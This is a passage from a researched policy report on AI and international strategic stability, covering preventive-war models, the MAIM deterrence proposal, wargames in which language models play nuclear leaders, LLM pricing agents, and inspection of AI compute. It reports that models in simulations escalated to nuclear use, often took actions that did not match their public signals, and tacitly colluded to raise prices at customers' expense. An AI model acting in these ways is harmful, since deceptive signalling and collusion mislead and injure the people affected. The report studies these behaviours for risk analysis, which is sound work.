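Ordinary failures can also look like attacks. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* that the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the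 outages. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to work on fixing security flaws that AI had found. Still, so many failures in one week could easily look coordinated, especially during a crisis with China.

### Attacking before a rival gets stronger

A state that expects its rival to grow much stronger may consider a preventive attack. War is costly, so both sides should normally prefer a deal. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives one reason they may fail to reach a deal: the rising side can't guarantee that it will keep its promises once it is stronger.

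Suppose two states, A and B, compete over something that yields 100 a year, and each values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. The whole stream is then worth 1,000. Each side loses 100 by going to war, and the winner takes everything. If B has a 50% chance of winning, it expects 400 from a war today.

Now suppose A's AI program will cut B's chance of winning to 10% by next year. B would expect to gain nothing from a war at that point, so A would have no reason to offer it anything. Even if A hands over the full 100 this year, peace is worth only 100 to B, so B attacks now. Both would rather split the stream equally forever, which is worth 500 to each, but they face a commitment problem because B can't trust A to keep sharing. A shift in power can lead to war even if each side knows everything about the other, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*.

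Whether B attacks depends heavily on how quickly capabilities grow. In this example, B attacks if its chance of winning will fall below about 43% within a year. If the chance falls by 5 points a year for eight years, it also ends up at 10%, but each year A can give B enough that year to make waiting worthwhile.

### When the rival may be arming in secret

The threat of a preventive attack may deter actors from starting a dangerous project if a rival can see it begin. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that war becomes possible when states can arm in secret and the resulting shift in power would be large.

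In a simple game of deterrence, A can start a secret project, which lowers its payoff by 10. If nobody stops the project, A gains 50 and B loses 100. B can attack, which ends any project, but B then loses 20 and A loses 100 whether or not it had a project. B's spies sometimes find proof of a project, and they never report one that doesn't exist. Without proof, B attacks only if it thinks the chance of a hidden project is at least 20%.

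| Chance that B finds proof of a project | How often A starts one | How often B attacks without proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 22% | 71% |
| 20% | 24% | 50% |
| 27% or more | never | never |

In the first three rows, four out of five attacks without proof hit a rival that has no project. B can't stop making these attacks, because A would then start a project every time. Once the chance of detection reaches 27%, A has more to lose than to gain from a project, and B has no reason to attack when it finds nothing. B can therefore deter A without seeing everything, but below that level many of its attacks hit innocent rivals.

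Higher stakes raise the share of projects B must be able to detect. Suppose the project is a superintelligence, and A's gain and B's loss are both ten times as large. B must then detect 82% of projects to deter A from starting one. If it detects fewer, it will attack without proof whenever it thinks the chance of a hidden project is above 2%.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence system based on this kind of threat. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics.

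The case for deterrence starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons fast enough to dominate everyone else, perhaps even by neutralising nuclear deterrence. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise not to do so. The most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without people, and this might also leave nobody in control of the result. Other powerful states would therefore want to sabotage the project. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the means they might use, from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

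Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such sabotage is feasible because the data centres' size and heat make them hard to put underground, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

On this account, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. MAIM is meant to make the threats more orderly. States would agree on a ladder of responses from mild to severe, keep discussing which activities would provoke them, and avoid protecting AI projects in ways that look like preparing to seek dominance. Over time they would add inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They call it preemption, but it is closer to a preventive attack, since the rival's superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

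### Can states see enough to make the threat work?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would often misjudge each other's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new AI model design and learn too late that China was ahead.

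Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing R1, a strong model that had cost much less to develop than leading American models. Arnold also points out that there is a lot to monitor, since at least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some at several sites. Spying could itself raise tensions, because the same spies could also steal the secrets needed to catch up. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to make its progress look slower than it is.

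Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and critics are wrong to compare MAIM with a world in which nobody considers sabotage. But this doesn't show that MAIM reduces the danger. A state that has promised to respond at a certain point may feel bound to act on weak evidence that its rival has reached it. Inspections could reduce such mistakes, but rivals would have to agree to them, and the threat has to work before then.

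The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how quickly a recursion could happen. David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that it could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most forecasts, which leaves plenty of time to respond. I find this only partly convincing. METR needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic with the company's help, and a foreign intelligence agency would have to work without such help. This objection largely fails if a recursion takes years, but if it takes three months, an agency might reach its conclusion after the project had finished.

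### Does the threat have a clear trigger?

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis also objects that MAIM's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a red line, the recursion, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. American generals have said that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how severe the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

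This answers the claim that every red line must be precise. But the American example concerns a power grid going down, which everyone can see. A recursion could begin gradually inside a company, as AI takes over one research task after another. The rival would then be unsure both where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it.

Another objection, from Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, is that sabotage may be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since a sabotaged project stops no matter who sabotaged it. This answer works well for attacks that stop the project, but less well for the lower rungs of their ladder, where a mild attack is meant to warn the rival that it has gone too far. The rival can't heed the warning if it doesn't know who sent it or doesn't realise there was an attack.

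The victim of a cyberattack may blame the damage on something else. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site for more than a year, and according to Baliga and colleagues, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers and saboteurs at home. If a worm had damaged an American data centre in the week of the November 2026 outages, its owners might well have taken the damage for one more failure. A state that wanted to send a warning would therefore have to admit to the attack, and the victim would then know whom to retaliate against.

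### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US policy institute, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the high-stakes version of the hidden project, if A loses only the project in an attack, B must detect 98% of projects to deter them, up from 82%. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis also questions whether the threat is credible, since sabotage might not stop a rival's progress.

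Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop a rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. It might choose safer methods to avoid provoking sabotage. And if it ignored every warning and protected its data centres anyway, others would know it was hostile.

The first two points are plausible, but they describe a way to slow a race rather than deter a bid for dominance. The last point is weak because companies also protect their models against thieves and foreign spies, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves complain that security is too lax. Others therefore couldn't easily tell whether better protection was a sign of hostility.

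Another objection is that nobody will get far enough ahead to justify an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect nuclear forces to survive a first strike and rivals to stay close, partly because they can steal each other's models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a lead of a few months into a huge one. Nobody can settle this in advance, but rivals will act on their fears about it. If they expect to stay close, they have little reason to attack, so MAIM makes little difference.

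### How likely is a preventive attack?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that deterrence would work. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's program. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over something that looks as harmless as software research.

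But leaders have taken such risks before. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to avoid a change in the balance of power. According to the paper, a preventive attack would be especially likely if one side could clearly see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly. The paper also identifies Taiwan as another possible reason for the two countries to fight, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

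Poor visibility could therefore prevent some attacks as well as cause others, because a government that can't see a recursion may not believe it is happening. The paper also describes the opposite danger, that leaders may not see their own weakness. A state could enter a confrontation wrongly expecting to win because it doesn't know that a rival has already hidden malicious code in the state's military networks.

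Some of the reasons for doubt will probably weaken. If independent evaluators keep measuring faster progress at leading companies, policymakers will find it harder to dismiss rapid self-improvement as science fiction. But the danger of attacking a nuclear power won't lessen unless AI really does threaten nuclear forces. For the next few years, quiet sabotage therefore seems more likely to me than open attack, and it is also the hardest kind of attack to attribute.

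### Can the leader reassure everyone else?

Patell and Guest look at the problem from the leader's side, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to. They call this restraint, a narrower idea than keeping to a safety limit.

Two problems make the promise hard to believe. A much stronger United States would have more to gain by breaking it and less to fear from other countries. Even if its current leaders are sincere, power may change them, or later leaders may not be sincere.

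States often show that they mean what they say by doing something expensive. That doesn't work well here if the money is gone whatever happens next, because a state that secretly plans to dominate its rivals has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a preventive attack, so it would spend the money too. Public promises work a little better, because a government that breaks one loses some of its reputation. But American voters may not punish their government for breaking a promise to China, and a dominant United States might not care what other countries think.

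Patell and Guest are more hopeful about penalties that would fall only on an actor that cheats. For example, the United States could put assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. But to deter cheating, the assets would have to be worth more to the United States than world domination.

Developers could offer a stronger guarantee against abuse by building AI that can't help attack other countries' sovereignty or that refuses to. But nobody knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and rivals would also have to rule out a hidden model without these limits. Even a model that has them might help invent a technology with military uses or develop a successor without such limits.

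Reassuring rivals is easier if they are already unsure about the threat. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50% chance that it would then use it against China. China would put the overall danger at 12.5%. If China would attack at anything above 10%, the United States needs only to lower the last figure to 40%. Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures for this, including regular diplomacy and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

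By the same arithmetic, openness could backfire. Suppose the United States proves that it is far ahead, and China raises the second figure to 90% in response. The overall danger is then 22.5%, and the United States has to get the last figure down to 22%. A leader that reveals its capabilities should therefore also offer convincing evidence of its intentions.

In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), concentrates on resilience. Inspired by measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, it proposes making AI systems and the infrastructure around them harder to disrupt, so that attacks are less useful. This is almost the opposite of MAIM, which needs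 AI projects to stay vulnerable.

The Cold War comparison supports resilience only up to a point. Missiles that could survive an attack made both sides safer, but neither side could use them to disarm the other, whereas a resilient AI project might protect what the rival fears. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country like Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. Resilience is therefore safest when rivals don't expect the protected project to give its owner a decisive advantage, or when they have good reason to believe the owner wouldn't use it against them.

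## How do AI systems behave when they face each other?

Researchers have begun to put AI systems in situations from game theory and record what the systems choose. Some experiments simulate nuclear crises between language models, and others simulate markets. A few test how people react when a rival hands decisions to machines.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games in different crises, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

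In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side could see what the other had signalled and done in earlier turns. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally turning into a more extreme one, and the rival couldn't tell that this was unintended.

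In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. In 76%, at least one side threatened strategic strikes, which hit the rival's homeland. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level of escalation, and its wins against the other models.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
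|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or worse | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or worse | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the simulation escalated each choice to all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a crisis in which each side feared a first strike.

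Across 268 nuclear threats and strikes, the rival de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

The scoring explains part of this. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. So a side that conceded while its rival held firm lost territory, and a nuclear strike on the last turn could win the game outright, as happened twice. In a real crisis, the loser might then destroy the winner with its surviving missiles. But the rules didn't force either side to escalate. In one crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear alerts and posturing. Two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4 and finished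 their game by turn 7.

### What a deadline changes

Nine of the games had no stated deadline, and in the other 12 the models knew which turn would be the last. Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond a strategic nuclear threat. Claude escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline.

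Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, much as the students in Friedman and Oprea's experiment abandoned restraint in the final seconds. But the deadlines came with different stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

The deadlines also didn't test speed of action, because they gave the models fewer turns but no less time to think in each one. So the result is more relevant to developers who expect the AI race to end soon than to a president who has ten minutes to judge a missile warning.

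### When a rival's record misleads

The models' actions matched their public signals about 70% of the time. Claude's and GPT-5.2's matched in 72–75% of turns, and Gemini's in 50%. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but they exceeded its signals 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% at high levels. Its rivals didn't adapt to this pattern, though it was visible in the record of play.

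A signal in this simulation couldn't work as a warning, because the rival saw it only after both sides had moved. It could only build a reputation, and reputations sometimes misled. In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear action on turn 18 but took a conventional one. Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it signalled, and predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. That turn, GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose it, and an accident turned the campaign into all-out war.

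Gemini had a full record of earlier actions, so better monitoring would not have helped it predict how GPT-5.2 would act when about to lose. Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that enough pressure can override, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this. A developer or state with a good record in calm years could be similarly hard to predict once it expected to lose the race.

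### How far can simulations stand in for real crises?

*Escalation risks from language models in military and diplomatic decision-making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier set of wargames among invented nations. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The newer models in Payne's study used nuclear weapons far more often, but they behaved more consistently and predicted one another fairly well except near deadlines. Because the two studies had different rules, the higher rate of nuclear use doesn't necessarily mean that newer models are more dangerous.

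One check is to ask models about nuclear decisions without a live opponent or a score, as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) did with eight models. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and each model answered every version of each scenario five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the rate at which models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. They chose nuclear use itself much less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, at 1.9% of its answers.

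Some of the difference from Payne's results comes from repetition. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. If two players each had an independent 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn, at least one would do so in about 46% of games. Payne saw tactical nuclear use or worse in 95% of his games. The rest of the difference could come from the scoring, the particular crises and models, or the way each side's escalation provoked the other's.

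The answers also varied a lot when nothing important had changed. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in a new random order each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. Another run of Payne's 21 games might therefore turn out quite differently. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when extra sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option.

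The language a model reasons in can also affect whether it escalates. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models a fixed history of nine rounds of escalation and asked only for the tenth decision. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Because the history was identical, the strategic situation can't explain the difference.

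These rates can't be used to estimate how likely a real war is. There has never been a nuclear war between great powers to compare them with, no cities are at risk in a simulation, and in a real government people would decide whether to act on a model's advice. Simulations are more useful for comparisons in which researchers change one condition and keep the rest fixed, as in the language test. They can also show that a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another.

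Payne kept visibility the same in every game. It would be a good condition to vary, and future studies could copy the design described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. In early 2023, people with at least ten years of national security experience played randomised crisis games that varied how much they knew about the extent of a rival's AI integration.

### Which kinds of conflict do models handle badly?

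*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios based on simple two-player games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits. In the main results, each model played both sides, and the researchers counted how often the two choices produced the best total outcome.

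| Game | The problem | Average for all models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by breaking a bargain | 47% | 2%, 98% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation is best for both, but risky if the other doesn't cooperate | 57% | 20%, 85% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 77% | 36%, 92% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to make the same choice but prefer different ones | 47% | 23%, 68% |
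| Coordination | Both simply want to make the same choice | 80% | 50%, 92% |

Across all scenarios, the models reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. The average for the prisoner's dilemma is higher than theory predicts for a game played once, but individual models ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When different models played each other, results were about 6 points worse overall, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

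Two of these games appeared earlier in this report, the stag hunt as the surprise-attack game and chicken as the territorial dispute. GPT-5.2 reached the best joint outcome in 91% of chicken scenarios but only 31% of stag hunts. Caution might explain both results. In chicken the cautious choice is to give way, while in a surprise-attack crisis it can be to strike first.

Models cooperated less when the scenario included numerical payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the share of best joint outcomes fell by about 11 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A military or company that gives a model tables of costs and benefits may therefore see less restraint than it expects from tests based on stories.

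The researchers also added text describing institutions that might help. In six models, a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes from 62% to about 93%. But in the game of chicken, some institutions made outcomes worse. Both sides refused to give way in 6% of the original scenarios, 26% when they could exchange messages and 38% when they had contracts. When models read that the other side would give way, they often did not give way themselves. Baliga and Sjöström's model of territorial disputes predicts this.

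These are all single decisions, so they can't show whether a threat of later punishment would have kept the models honest. The models also only read about a mediator they could trust completely, but real rivals would have to find one.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Markets provide better evidence about repeated play. Economists have long worried that pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without an agreement between the firms that use them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed this with Q-learning, the simple method of learning from rewards discussed earlier. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), the same researchers hid rivals' choices behind random changes in demand, much as Green and Porter had. The programs still learned to collude. They responded to low prices, including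 some caused by weak demand, with temporary price wars.

Language models can reach similar results without first training on the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of a DeepSeek model set prices for competing sellers. The sellers couldn't talk to each other and didn't know the formula for demand. They saw their own sales and profits and, in most versions of the experiment, their rivals' prices. Their instructions included how much to value future profits. The researchers ran each version ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

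Two sellers who cared only about the current round should charge about $1.47, while a single firm controlling both would charge about $1.92. Two patient sellers settled at $1.80, and two that placed no value on the future settled at $1.47. The average price was $1.62 when only one seller was patient, and $1.58 when both were patient but only one could see the other's past prices. Patience and visibility therefore both helped keep sellers from undercutting each other, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

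Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. All three percentages are measured against the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price should fall as sellers are added, so the percentages probably understate the gap. The table instead uses a separate competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the paper's demand formula.

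| Sellers | Competitive price | Price they charged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $1.51, not settled | 15% |

By the same formula, three sellers charged exactly what a monopolist would. Prices took more than twice as long to settle with four sellers, and never settled with five. Collusion seems to become harder beyond three sellers, but even the lowest price among the five in round 1,000 was noticeably higher than competition would predict.

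A language model and a Q-learning program competing as sellers never settled on a shared price, perhaps because neither could interpret the other's moves. A large and a small language model did settle, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. They reached almost the same price as two equal models but took more than twice as long, so a gap in capability doesn't always prevent AI actors from cooperating.

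The prices alone don't prove that the sellers were deterring one another with threats. The sellers' written reasons mention avoiding price wars, but Keppo and colleagues treat these only as suggestive evidence. The experiments mostly used one model in a simple market, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real shops.

This arrangement is stable and benefits the sellers, but it harms their customers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes other examples. Firms run by language models with a memory of past play have divided up markets by specialising in different goods, without exchanging messages. Online platforms and sellers can also independently learn to exploit the biases of the AI agents that shop for consumers. AI developers could harm outsiders in a similar way if they found a stable arrangement that suited all of them, such as quietly not competing on safety.

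### When people face automated rivals

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that tested how people handle automated forces. In the scenario, China dominated the region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous weapons, according to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also gave their systems more or less autonomy to signal how determined they were.

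RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding a rival's signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If a state slowed its forces to calm a crisis, a rival's automated forces might not respond. This conclusion comes from one exploratory game in which people imagined what future weapons would do, so it shows one way escalation could happen but not how often it would.

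A leader might also give up control deliberately to strengthen a threat. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, because the leader could back down at the last moment. A computer that launches automatically removes that option. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether this makes threats more convincing. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack on Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Vladimir Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

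Among 800 British citizens, the automated threat raised the average estimated chance of a Russian nuclear attack by about 12 percentage points. Strong opposition to crossing Putin's line rose from about 11% to 20%. A second survey of about 1,060 people used less dramatic wording. They again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to back down wasn't statistically significant.

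The results were different for 117 members of the British Parliament. They put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39% in both versions, yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down. There is evidence that automation helps a threat succeed, but it is uneven.

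The scenario also makes the threat unusually easy to believe, because British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on. A real government would have to judge whether a rival was bluffing. If it wrongly decided the system was off, it might cross the line and trigger the launch. A state that wanted to use this kind of threat would therefore need to prove its system worked while protecting it from hackers.

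Automated threats also have political drawbacks. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) compared them with vague threats that didn't mention nuclear weapons explicitly. The automated threats made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, support higher military spending and become less willing to give up nuclear weapons. A state that wins one crisis with an automated threat might therefore face a better-armed rival in the next.

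The largest danger is that an automated system removes the chance to check. A machine that launches at the first sign of an attack can't wait for a second reading the way leaders could in the earlier warning example. This is also part of why its threat is believable. The public in the first survey thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely with automation, but the members of Parliament saw no significant difference. Between 42% and 47% of the public in that survey still supported crossing Putin's line. If a government crossed it, its first aircraft could set off a nuclear launch that Putin himself might have called off.

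## Can inspection give enough visibility without exposing secrets?

Anthropic let METR look inside the company but kept the right to redact the published findings. Rival states would find such a bargain harder to reach because the inspectors might be working for the other side. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. A state could usually prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival look, but it refuses because the rival might also learn how to attack it.

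In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other can offer a deal or respond with force or an arms build-up of its own. A deal has to meet two requirements. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state doesn't try it. But what they learn must not help the second state so much that it would rather break the deal and attack. In simple form, a deal is possible only when

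openness needed to deter cheating ≤ openness the inspected state can safely allow.

Suppose a state would gain 60 from a secret weapons programme that nobody discovered and lose 40 if inspectors caught it. Inspection deters the state if the chance of catching it is at least 60%. Satellites alone give a 30% chance, and each site the state opens adds 10 percentage points, so it has to open at least three sites. The inspecting state values the deal at 50 and an attack at 30 plus 5 for each site its inspectors have seen, so it has no reason to attack if they see four or fewer. A deal therefore works with three or four open sites.

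If the sites hold more military secrets, so that opening each one adds 10 to the value of an attack, the state can safely open only two, and no deal is possible even though both sides would prefer one. A more tempting programme also rules out a deal. If the programme is worth 360, inspectors need a 90% chance of catching it, which requires opening six sites. But if satellites alone gave a 60% chance of catching the programme, the original deal would need no inspections.

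Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. They prove that without it, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was, because the inspected state could safely open everything to inspection.

### Why Iraq blocked inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the risk that inspectors would also learn about Saddam Hussein's personal security. He lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his protection.

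Saddam had good reason to worry, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. In the earlier deterrence game, this corresponds to attacking a rival without proof when the rival has no project.

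The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are good evidence that the trade-off shaped Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off, which is harder to establish. A government that already wanted to remove Saddam might have gone to war even with proof that he had disarmed.

### Is a training cluster more like a missile or a fermenter?

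The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to AI. They consider how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart, and they come across more unrelated secrets when the technology is more widely used.

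Missiles in silos do well on both scales because they are large, stay in one place and have few other uses. Biotechnology does badly on both because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets.

A large training cluster falls between the two. Its size, power supply and cooling make it easy to recognise. But a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from outside, and the same chips may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Agreeing to limit how many large clusters a country may have is therefore closer to the missile case, while agreeing to limit what they may compute is closer to the fermenter.

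Governments can influence how much an inspection exposes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

### What inspectors could watch

The table compares five sources of evidence. Hardware attestation means that a chip produces a signed record of its own work.

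| Evidence | What it reveals | What else it gives away | When the warning comes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and locations | Who could train a large model | How fast a country could expand, and where it is short of chips | Before training | What the chips are doing |
| Satellite images of data centres | Where large sites are | Little that satellites don't already show | During construction | Small or disguised sites |
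| Electricity use | Undeclared sites that run day and night | Working patterns of ordinary businesses | Weeks after a site starts up | Sites that share a larger user's meter |
| Training logs | What the operator says it ran | Methods, data and the pace of experiments | During training at best | Anything left out of the log |
| Hardware attestation | What the chips really ran | Possibly as much as the logs, depending on the design | During training | Chips outside the scheme |

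Chips are a good place to start inspection because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three firms make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain untraced even after more work. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimates that about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could carry out a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set their limit at 10²⁷ operations. If the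 million untraced chips are about as powerful as H100s, they could carry out fifty such runs.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten put the minimum detectable size at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because sites of that size need unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. But it applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

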